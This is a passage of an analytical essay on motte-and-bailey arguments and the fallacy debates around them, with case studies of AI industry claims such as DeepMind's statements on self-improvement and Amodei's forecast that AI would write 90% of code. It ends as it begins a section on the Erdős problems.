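| A bold claim that nobody has challenged | A claim in need of evidence, which the critic should request |
| A challenge that the speaker ignored | A refusal to defend the claim |
| A challenge, and a poor defence of the bold claim | A badly defended claim |
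| A reply that defends only the modest claim, and nothing since | A retreat, with the bold claim left hanging |
| All five tests met once | A retreat and a return on this claim |
| All five tests met repeatedly | A motte-and-bailey doctrine |

Several of these verdicts match breaches of the rules for reasonable discussion in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023). People who put forward a view may not refuse to defend it when asked, so ignoring a challenge is a fault in itself. They also may not maintain a view after an inconclusive defence of it, as a speaker does by returning to the bold claim. Critics may not attack a view that the other side never put forward.

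Ordinary people seem to share at least some of these standards. In a project that ran from 1996 to 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and a colleague showed people short invented dialogues and asked them to rate one contribution on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Contributions that protected a view from criticism instead of defending it scored 2.68 on average, against 4.67 for comparable contributions that broke no rule. The researchers did not ask about speakers who later return to a view they had failed to defend, so the results support the fifth test only indirectly.

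Later experiments found that people are more forgiving when a bad move in an argument resembles a good one. For example, they judged a threat less harshly if it could pass for friendly advice. A retreat can likewise pass for a clarification, particularly to someone who sees the reply but not the advertisements before and after it.

If the critic can't find a reply or an old version of a page, they should say so in the verdict. Without that document, the test is unresolved, and the critic shouldn't settle it by guessing what the speaker intended.

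### How many returns make a pattern

In 2016, a blogger objected to Shackel that some people can defend more of a position than others. The blogger saw nothing wrong with surrounding a core of secure claims with guesses. People explore new ideas that way, often without knowing exactly which claims are secure.

On this view, the only fault is repeatedly switching between the core and the outer position during an argument. Someone who falls back to the core and stays there has done nothing wrong, and neither has someone who returns with a proper defence of the outer position. Shackel's phrase in the Practical Ethics post was "systematic vacillation", so he arguably should have required repeated switching all along.

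The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to insist on a return as well as a retreat. It also affects what should count as new support. Suppose a press officer answers the law firm with the news test because she knows of no other evidence. A week later, an engineer at the company sends the firm the results of a contracts trial that finished in January. The trial should count as new support even though it is older than the retreat, because it is new to the exchange and the company has now defended its claim.

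Researchers can also protect themselves by labelling their guesses. Someone who writes "we suspect that this will carry over to contracts" has not asserted that it will, so they have no bold claim to retreat from unless they later treat the guess as a result.

Even a real return may be accidental, for instance if the marketing department reused old text. To illustrate how much each stage adds, suppose 100 companies are challenged on a bold claim, and ten of them depend on switching between the two claims.

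- All 10 switchers answer with the modest claim, but so do 30 of the others, who are clarifying or being careful. A critic who accused all 40 would be right about 10 of them, or 25%.
- Of those 40, 8 switchers and 3 others go back to the bold claim without new evidence. A critic who waited until then would be right in 8 cases out of 11, or 73%.
- Somebody challenges those 11 again, and 6 switchers and 1 other go through the same cycle. An accusation would now be right in 6 cases out of 7, or 86%.

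Nobody knows the real proportions. But if honest speakers often give careful replies and seldom return to a claim they couldn't defend, a retreat alone is weak evidence of a motte-and-bailey, and most of the evidence comes from the return.

### The fallacy fork

A more general objection is that people should stop looking for named tricks in arguments altogether. *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) presents this objection as a dilemma called the "fallacy fork". A strict definition of a fallacy, as a plainly invalid form of argument, fits hardly any real cases, but a definition loose enough to fit what people actually say also covers good reasoning.

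Their examples include the fallacy of assuming that whatever came before an event caused it. Almost nobody makes the mistake in that bald form. People say things more like "I ate some wild mushrooms, and now I feel sick, so it was probably the mushrooms". That inference is sensible because some mushrooms are poisonous. It would be weaker if the speaker were a passenger who gets airsick and whose plane had just taken off. The argument has the same form in both cases, but background facts make it stronger in the first.

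Boudry, in *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, recently restated the case for general readers and added a classroom story. He used to ask students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They found them everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies when examined closely. When he tried the exercise himself, he found almost none. He concluded that people who have to find fallacies, and can't, loosen their standards for what counts as one. He allows a few exceptions, such as the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

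The fork would apply to motte-and-bailey charges as well. A critic who demanded an explicit bold claim, an explicit retreat and an explicit return would find few cases. If a strong statement followed by a more careful one were enough, the charge would also catch scientists who simply qualified a claim when someone in the audience asked about it.

### Replies to the fork

The blog post *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017) accepts the fork but denies that it makes fallacies useless. Some people are plainly tall even though no sharp line separates tall people from short ones. The post places most real fallacies between the two prongs, where speakers qualify a bad argument just enough to make it sound reasonable. One example is the excuse that demons are too crafty to let anyone film them during an exorcism. The post also reports that Pigliucci, who developed the fork with two co-authors, disagreed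 with Boudry's final conclusion.

Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes that very few arguments look like the textbook examples of fallacies. Aikin compares fallacies to negligence, which takes many forms but always involves roughly the same failure to be careful enough. On this account, a plausible charge of fallacy obliges the arguer to answer, perhaps by supplying missing evidence, and the charge may turn out to be wrong.

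In *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, Hinton and Wagemans (2025) trace the problem to labels that both describe an argument and condemn it. A critic who already suspects a fault is likely to describe the argument in a way that makes the fault appear. Hinton and Wagemans propose identifying the type of argument first, without judging it, and only then assessing it against stated standards. They designed this procedure for single arguments, so it doesn't transfer directly to a series of statements, but a critic can still apply the principle by listing who said what and when before deciding whether anyone behaved badly.

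These replies allow for careful criticism of arguments in general. A charge based on a dated record has a further defence, because it doesn't depend on the form of an argument. The fork requires good and bad arguments to have the same form and differ only in context. The five tests cover that context directly, including what the speaker said first, who objected, and what evidence the speaker had added by the time of the return.

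Boudry comes close to accepting this for straw men. In *Escaping The Fallacy Fork* (2017), he points out that attributing a view to someone who doesn't hold it is a false claim, not an error of reasoning, and that the only way to settle a straw man accusation is by "going back and looking at what exactly has been said". He also describes people who make a claim and then cry "straw man" when challenged. They are retreating too, and the same kind of check would expose it. In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), Boudry and Braeckman had already applied Shackel's label to pseudoscientists who switch between versions of a theory.

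Boudry and colleagues apply a version of the fork to rule-based accounts such as van Eemeren and Garssen's, and it poses a harder challenge to the five tests. Rules for resolving a disagreement apply only when people are trying to resolve one. Candidates in a televised presidential debate are trying to win votes, so it would be odd to criticise them for refusing to give ground. A company could make the same defence of its advertising.

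The charge doesn't depend on what the company was trying to do. The law firm may dismiss its translators because of the advertisement, and it can fairly object if the company knew that its evidence covered only news articles. But this objection rests on a claim about what sellers owe their customers, which logic alone can't establish. A critic who makes a similar charge against a campaigner or a researcher therefore has to say what that person owed the audience.

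The test for a missing retraction also relies on a supposed fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The critic finds no retraction and concludes that there wasn't one. Boudry and colleagues explain that such reasoning is sound when the missing evidence would probably have been found if it existed. The absence of bodies or missing babies is good evidence against stories of cults that sacrifice infants, because real sacrifices would almost certainly have produced such evidence. Gaps in the fossil record are poor evidence against evolution, since few animals ever become fossils. So the critic's search is worth most when a retraction would have been easy to find, for example if the company keeps a public list of corrections. If the company might have apologised privately to each customer, finding nothing on its website means much less.

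The fork still partly applies where the tests call for judgement, especially about whether a speaker knowingly conveyed something. Boudry and colleagues note that people often hint at claims rather than state them, which gives them several ways to avoid being held to those claims. Counting only explicit statements would miss most advertising, but counting everything that some reader inferred would hold careful speakers responsible for other people's mistakes.

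A related dispute concerns how much a defender may add to the words of a claim. Godden and Zenker objected that rescuing an alleged fallacy always means bringing in something from outside the text, such as its context. Paglieri, in *Don't worry, be gappy! On the unproblematic gappiness of fallacies*, replied that ordinary arguments also leave things unstated, usually without harm. Both points apply to the translation company, which may fairly say that readers could see the chart but can't fairly rely on a technical meaning of "professional" that its customers had never come across.

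The complaint that clear cases are rare may well be true of full motte-and-bailey doctrines, since a critic has to document both a challenge and a return. That would be a reason to make the accusation less often. Boudry's students relaxed their standard because they had to either find a fallacy or report nothing. A critic who can also report an ignored challenge, or a retreat with no return so far, has less reason to overstate the evidence.

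The critic may not need the motte-and-bailey label. Boudry and colleagues would rather use suspected fallacies as prompts for questions. Stephen Downes kept teaching fallacies but changed his method, and he tells students to reconstruct the reasoning and show where it goes wrong without naming the fallacy. In the translation case, the critic could print the dated record, consisting of the 2 March advertisement, the law firm's question, the reply and the September advertisement, and ask the company what it had learned about contracts in between.

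## Deciding whose claim it is

In the translation example, one company made every statement, so a dated record could settle what it had done. In public arguments about AI, the bold claim and the modest one often come from different people. Suppose an investor in the company writes that professional translators are finished. When somebody asks the company's research director about the claim, she says only that the system did well on a news test. The director has retreated only if the investor's claim was in some way hers too.

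### Shackel and Sotala

Shackel addressed this defence in 2014. He argued that a doctrine, unlike a fallacy, can belong to many people at once, so critics may treat its declared adherents as a group and expose those who make the bold claims "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

Treating statements by different members of a group as one position is reasonable when the members have signed up to the same claims. If a party's candidates promise tax cuts at rallies while its economists tell journalists that the manifesto promises only a review, a voter can object to the party's position without finding anyone who said both things. This works less well for a loose movement, because people who call themselves AI safety researchers have told us what they work on, but not which claims they accept.

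Kaj Sotala, a writer on the rationalist forum LessWrong, thinks the accusation does more harm than good. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes an invented conversation, based on several real ones, in which a critic says that rationalists want to base all their thinking on explicit calculation. Sotala points to articles in which rationalists recommend using emotion and intuition as well. The critic replies that those articles are "just the motte", and could dismiss any other article the same way.

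Sotala then imagines three groups.

- Group A always makes and defends the modest claim.
- Group B always makes and defends the bold claim.
- Group C makes the bold claim but defends the modest one when challenged.

A member of A who denies believing the bold claim can link to evidence, but the critic can also link to C's retreats, and will be right about C. The member of A can hardly reply that those are different people, because the groups have no names or membership lists and may have divided the work on purpose. Sotala notes that the youth organisations of Finnish political parties often make more radical claims than the parties do. This is probably partly strategy and partly youth, and the parties benefit because nobody can tell how much is due to each.

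Sotala doesn't say that nobody should ever make the accusation, but warns that people who make it may never change their minds. An honest member of A would disclaim the bold claim, and so would somebody covering for B. If both are about equally likely to do so, the disclaimer is no evidence either way. The critic is wrong to treat it as confirmation, and the member of A can't clear themselves by repeating it. To do that, they need an observation that is more likely if A is independent of B than if A relies on B.

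### Asking A to disown B

Several commenters on Sotala's post suggested checking whether A will disown the bold claim in public. One described someone who insists in private that their group doesn't believe the claim, refuses to post "this is false" where the group would see it, and the next day shares another member's post asserting it. Another commenter was suspicious of anyone who gains a lot from B's claims and never challenges them, and compared this to the "good cop, bad cop" routine.

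As an invented example of how informative the answer can be, suppose a critic thinks a member of A is equally likely to be independent of B or to rely on B. Suppose also that, when asked, independent people disown B's claim 60% of the time and people who rely on B disown it 10% of the time.

- If the person disowns the claim, the probability that they are independent rises from 50% to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.
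- If they refuse, it falls to 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%.

A refusal is the weaker evidence because independent people often have other reasons to refuse, such as being busy or not wanting a public quarrel with colleagues. One commenter also pointed out that if strangers can get answers by threatening your reputation, you will spend a lot of time answering them. It would be fairer to ask once, about a specific sentence, and to say beforehand what answer would be enough.

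Another proposal was to make the charge only against a single person who shifts between the claims, in one work or in several meant to be consistent. This would protect A and B completely. But an organisation could then escape the charge by giving the bold claims to its sales staff and the modest ones to its scientists, which is the arrangement Shackel wanted to expose.

A further comment suggests a way to keep Shackel's point without accusing people who didn't make the claim. If a group has leaders, designated representatives or a published statement of what it believes, a critic can hold the group to what its representatives say, though individual members may still disagree. Companies and campaign organisations meet this condition, but "AI optimists" and "doomers" do not.

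When a group has no representatives, an apparent motte-and-bailey often has an innocent explanation. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a hypothetical online discussion in which twelve people each defend one of four claims, two bold and two modest, with slight differences within each pair. Someone arguing with all twelve feels as if they are facing one opponent who keeps changing position. Telling the twelve to stop switching achieves nothing, because none of them has switched.

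### Hedge drift

The bold claim may also start as the modest one and lose its qualifications as others repeat it. Suppose a researcher writes that a system "matched translators on news articles in our test". A journalist drops "in our test", a blogger drops "on news articles", and readers are told that AI matches translators. Stefan Schubert called this hedge drift. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes his passage on it at length and applies the idea to campaigns about AI risk.

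Schubert thought that some authors might welcome the drift. They would benefit from the bold claim without asserting it, and would be harder to catch than a speaker who switches back and forth. The tests in the previous section would fail at the first step against such an author unless the critic could show that the author had knowingly conveyed the bold claim.

Schubert also argued that authors bear some responsibility for the drift even when they don't want it, because it happens so often that they should expect it. Failing to prevent a misunderstanding when fairly simple means would do so comes close, on this view, to intellectual dishonesty. The argument depends on whether the means really are simple. Readers of Schubert's essay objected that careful titles are dull, so an author who uses them loses attention to less careful colleagues. If journalists ignored every cautious paper, the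 news might even get worse.

Drift can also hurt the organisation that made the original claim. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, became known mainly for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It had always thought only a minority of people should do this, and it came to believe the simplified version had put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its advice. It would have been wrong to accuse the charity of hiding behind its caveats.

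### Where exaggerated health news comes from

If journalists usually added the exaggeration themselves, it would be unfair to attribute it to the researchers. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested whether they do by comparing 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories.

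The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did, and they looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's. The second was causal claims based on correlations, which they judged on a scale where "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". The third was conclusions about humans drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

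Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained exaggeration, depending on the kind. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work on 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The table shows how often news stories contained exaggeration in each study.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
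| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and for conclusions about humans held up well, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may explain this. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist sensibly added that people shouldn't eat too much of it, the researchers had to count that advice as exaggerated.

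These figures also let us estimate what share of exaggerated news stories followed an exaggerated press release. Multiplying the 2011 rates by the number of stories in each group gives roughly 71% for causal claims, 76% for advice and 86% for conclusions about humans. So a critic who found an exaggerated story in that sample had good reason to check the university's press release, but would have been wrong to assume it was to blame, because about three in ten of the exaggerated causal claims had not been exaggerated in the press release.

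Both studies are correlational, so some papers may lead press officers and journalists to make the same mistake independently, although other research suggests that press releases are the main source of science news. Sumner and colleagues also note that universities seldom issue a press release without the scientists' approval. They conclude that "most of the responsibility for exaggeration must lie with the scientific authors", but ultimately blame competition between universities and pressure on journalists.

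The studies also bear on the objection that careful authors lose attention. In 2011, the news covered 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other comparisons in the two studies were also inconclusive, but in all six the exaggerated press releases got more coverage, by 1 to 12 percentage points. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Careful press releases may therefore get less attention, but the difference is probably too small to excuse a university that knows its press release is misleading.

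These percentages for universities don't carry over directly to AI companies, but the method does. Before blaming the company or the press for a bold claim, a critic can compare the technical report, the company's announcement and the news story to find where the qualification disappeared.

### Rules for attributing a claim to an organisation

Four checks help to decide whether a claim belongs to an organisation or only to somebody connected with it.

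1. Check whether the speaker had authority to speak for the organisation on that subject. A chief executive usually does. An engineer may have it for her own project, but an investor or a former employee normally doesn't.
2. Look at the channel. An advertisement, a press release or a safety report commits the organisation, and a remark at a party does not. A personal account counts as an official channel if the company uses it to announce products.
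3. Ask who benefits if people believe the bold claim, and include rivals and journalists as well as the organisation itself.
4. Find out whether the organisation knew that people were misreading it, and whether it corrected them.

A claim is normally the organisation's own if someone with the authority to speak for it makes the claim through an official channel. Benefiting from a claim is never enough by itself to make it the organisation's, just as a restaurant isn't responsible for a flattering review it had no part in. A critic can use benefit only as a guide to where to look.

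A failure to correct a misreading counts for more, but no organisation can answer every mistaken post. We should expect a correction when the misreading is prominent, people are likely to act on it, and correcting it would be easy. If an organisation shares an article that makes the mistake, or quotes it to customers, it has adopted the claim and can't blame the journalist. The organisation's simplest precaution is to rule out the bold reading in advance. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* similarly advises that campaigners who ask people to agree to a simple statement should openly state any larger aim behind it.

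### Google DeepMind on self-improvement

Two statements from Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October for its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that AI had not greatly sped up the whole process of developing AI. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

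On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement "a major factor" in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both claims belong to Google DeepMind. The safety report is an official document, and in the same month *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety on the company blog. Kavukcuoglu has run the lab since August and announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), so he was hardly giving an outsider's opinion.

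What he said is less certain. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, a Spanish version of the Financial Times article, paraphrases the remark rather than quoting it. In that version, Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent jump in capabilities and the faster pace of releases to advances in recursive self-improvement. That is stronger than "a major factor", which leaves room for other causes. The headline's wording, that the jump "is due to" self-development, is stronger still.

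The two articles also explain the term differently. The News International describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, while Acento describes a technique that lets AI systems improve themselves. The first description fits the October findings well, but the second suggests something much closer to the intelligence explosion in Alexander's singularity example. The critic should get the recording or a full transcript before choosing between them.

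Both statements could be true and made in good faith. Suppose human work alone improves a lab's models by ten points a quarter. A year later the remaining problems are harder, and people alone would manage only seven points, but AI tools add three. Progress has not accelerated, yet AI accounts for almost a third of it. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant faster releases, since Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI could help a lab finish and ship more models without making its research much faster.

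Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score on its internal index of capabilities to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. If the gains Kavukcuoglu described in November include Argon's, the company has given two different explanations for the same improvement. Each explanation suited its audience, since readers of a safety report want to hear that AI isn't yet speeding up its own development, while investors and customers may be impressed to hear that it is.

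This is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show a motte-and-bailey. The modest claim came first and wasn't a reply to anyone who had challenged the bold one, so the lab has neither retreated to the modest claim nor returned to the bold one. A critic could ask the lab which gains self-improvement contributed to, how it measured the contribution, and whether it still stands by the October finding. The charge would become plausible if the lab answered by citing only AI's help to its engineers, then kept telling investors that its AI improves itself.

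### Anthropic and "surrendering free will"

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

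Amodei answered the same day in a post on X. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that it is "absurd to suggest that I do". He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI carrying out particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which reprints Axios's follow-up, lists his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought giving AI more freedom to act in such tasks was often clearly desirable.

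The bold claim about handing over power came from some of Amodei's employees, and its strongest wording came from Axios, so this move to a modest claim about driverless cars isn't necessarily a retreat. An employee who thinks that humanity should often hand over decision-making power hasn't said that it should surrender free will, because people can hand over many decisions and still keep their free will. But the headline refers to "surrendering human free will", and the page's title presents the views of some staff as an "Anthropic vision". The rivals in the story, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had called for humans to stay in charge without naming Anthropic.

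The attribution rules mostly favour Amodei. He has the authority to speak for Anthropic, while the employees, as far as the report shows, were giving their own opinions. He also corrected the bold reading within hours. Rivals had more to gain from that reading than Anthropic, which had listed its shares only the week before and so had little to gain from a reputation for wanting machines to rule. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei accused rivals of using slogans. But the listing also gave Amodei a reason to deny the view whether or not he held it, so his denial is weaker evidence of what he thinks than of what the company is prepared to stand by.

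It is still unclear whether Amodei's earlier remarks conflict with his post. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the post did not address them, and Axios stood by its report. The remarks may be consistent with the post, because he could have meant tasks like driving a car, which is life-critical and which he openly supports letting AI do. If he was talking about courts or armies, they would conflict with it. As with any other bold claim, the critic has to find the interviews and read the sentences around the remarks.

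Anthropic also told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic doesn't disown the employees' view by saying this, because people could choose to hand over decisions to a system that had never resisted them. Amodei comes closer to disowning it when he distinguishes between tasks and governing, but some work is both. A critic wanting a clearer answer could ask Anthropic whether an AI system that decided asylum claims would be completing a task or governing people.

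## Capability claims: AI-written code and the Erdős problems

A critic would have to track down old interviews to settle what Amodei meant about life-critical decisions. The record is much better for a forecast he made in 2025 about computer code, and for posts about mathematics by OpenAI staff later that year. In both cases the original words survive, someone challenged them, and the speakers replied publicly.

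### "90 percent of the code"

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said he thought that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprints both sentences from a news report of the time. The longer transcript in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* shows that he expected programmers to still specify what an app should do and make the main design decisions.

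Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or what would count as writing it. His claim can be read in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence.

- All code: AI writes 90% of the code that anybody produces, at any company.
- Anthropic's merged code: AI writes 90% of the lines that Anthropic accepts into its shared codebase.
- Any useful code at Anthropic: AI writes 90% of a larger total, which includes throwaway work such as a script that an engineer runs once.

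The natural reading of Amodei's forecast is "all code", since he named no company and talked about what "the world" would look like. In the Redwood Research analysis, Ryan Greenblatt judged the forecast on Anthropic's code alone and called this a charitable interpretation.

In early September, as the six months ran out, The Information published a column on why the forecast hadn't come true. Its reporters took Amodei to mean all code, and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade his forecast. Claude gave it an F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is poor evidence, but the reporters also quoted a software start-up founder who found 90% believable for the parts of an app that users see and thought the share was significantly lower for the systems behind them.

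The same month, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Some people may have made that mistake, but the objection in The Information was about who wrote the code rather than whether engineers kept their jobs.

In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff began to restate this as 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei added the qualifiers "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Some news articles then reported the 90% as a figure for the whole company.

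### Which code the figures counted

Greenblatt published his analysis a little over seven months after the forecast. He estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and about 50% across the company. If all useful code counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the 50%. He also warned that the figure for all useful code depends heavily on what one includes.

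The claimed share of code written by AI kept rising. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. Cherny put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%", but a company spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. Anthropic should be held to the lower range, because the spokesperson has the authority to speak for the whole company and Cherny has it only for Claude Code.

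Later in 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The table sets these figures against the possible readings.

| Reading | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All code | 20–25% of production code (Claude's estimate, in The Information) | About 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the US (a study in *Science*, cited by Nolan) | Possibly 90% or more of new lines (Daring Fireball) |
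| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% (Redwood Research) | No figure | More than 80% (Anthropic) |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than 50% (Redwood Research) | No figure | 90% or more (leaders' estimates, cited by Anthropic) |
| Anthropic's code, measure not stated | "70, 80, 90%", then 90% "on many teams" (Amodei) | 70–90% (spokesperson); "pretty much 100%" (Cherny) | No figure |

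Amodei may have been right about Anthropic by October 2025 under the broadest definition of code. He was far off for merged code, and even further off for all code. The spring figure for all code is a blogger's guess, and nobody seems to have measured it.

The figures in the bottom row come from public statements by Amodei, Cherny and the spokesperson. None of the three said there whether they were counting only merged lines or everything, so readers couldn't have placed the figures in the rows above.

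Anthropic finally explained the difference in a footnote. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the unattributed lines came from other automatic tools.

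A rough calculation supports Anthropic on this point. Anthropic reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, when nearly all of it was written without Claude. If Claude had written exactly 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the entire 2024 amount, and engineers would be writing more code by hand than they did before they had Claude Code. That is hard to believe at a company where some engineers have stopped writing code by hand altogether, so Claude's true share is probably higher than the share Anthropic can attribute to it.

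### Lines of code and work done

None of these percentages measures how much more work engineers get done. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of code a day by hand, and AI now writes 90% of its code. The engineers might write 10 lines and AI the other 90, in which case the team produces as much as before. Or the engineers might still write 100 lines while AI adds 900 that nobody would have bothered with before, in which case the team produces ten times as many lines.

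Daring Fireball's post suggests that the industry has moved towards the version with 900 extra lines. AI tools now produce apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI's share of code can approach 100% even if people write as much as before. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, it would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code.

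Time spent on other work also limits the gain. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI cuts that to zero, the same work takes 60% of a week, so the engineer gets about 1.7 times as much done (1/0.6). Anthropic makes the same point using Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. As Claude writes more code, human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

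Anthropic has published two estimates of the productivity gain from AI. The larger is the eightfold rise in merged lines of code per engineer, which it describes as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines measure quantity, not quality. The smaller is from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway.

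Anthropic says that both of its estimates are probably too high. It expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites research by the testing organisation METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The placement of these caveats is less careful. *When AI builds itself* gives the eightfold figure near the top without a caveat, and explains only much later that it overstates productivity. The two passages also use different baselines: the opening compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, and the later passage compares it with 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two comparisons shouldn't give exactly the same multiple. A journalist who quotes only the opening will repeat the figure without its qualification, which Anthropic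 could have prevented by moving one sentence.

### Did Amodei retreat?

The first evidence for the diagnosis is that the claim narrowed. In March 2025 Amodei forecast how much code AI would write, without limiting the forecast to any company. By September he was defending a range of figures for Anthropic, and in October, when Benioff repeated the claim back to him, a figure for many of its teams. Each version was easier to defend than the last. He knew the forecast had been challenged, because he mentioned people who thought it was wrong. As chief executive of an AI company, he also gains if people believe that his forecasts come true and that AI is advancing quickly.

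Amodei never clearly withdrew the earlier versions either. Greenblatt thinks Amodei took back "absolutely true" when he added "on many teams", but did it so casually that journalists can hardly be blamed for missing it. An Anthropic employee also claimed at The Curve, a conference, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Greenblatt considers plainly false at the time. If employees were repeating the strong version, the company had a good reason to correct it.

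On the other hand, the qualification came seconds after the claim, in answer to the first question about it. Someone who depends on a bold claim doesn't usually give it up so easily. Greenblatt concedes that anyone who read the whole exchange carefully could have come away with nearly the right idea, and that people often misquote Amodei. For instance, Amodei said that AI "may" write "essentially all" code, and people often repeat this as a firm prediction.

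A missed forecast also doesn't show that the forecaster did anything wrong. Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Forecasts can be compared in bits, where a one-bit lead means having given twice the probability to what actually happened. Greenblatt reckoned that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, so he must have put the chance of failure at slightly more than 70%. That is a respectable win, but even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 65% will be wrong about one time in three.

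The charge is weakest on showing a return to the stronger claim. The closest example is the move from "70, 80, 90%" in September to "absolutely true" in October, apparently without new evidence. But the September range already included 90%, so calling it a retreat from that figure is a stretch. When Anthropic's leaders later spoke of 90% or more, Claude was writing much more of the code, and the company went on to explain what the estimate covered. The record also doesn't show Amodei claiming again, after October, that the original forecast had come true for all code.

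A fair reading is that Amodei retreated from his bold claim without withdrawing it. His October statement was false of Anthropic's merged code, and when questioned he qualified it but left others to work out how the two versions differed. Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure and say what it measured, and the company eventually did so in *When AI builds itself*.

Amodei has since made a similar forecast. According to Nolan, he predicted in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. A critic could write out the possible readings of the forecast now, before anyone knows which one will suit Amodei.

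### Ten "unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them at erdosproblems.com. When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

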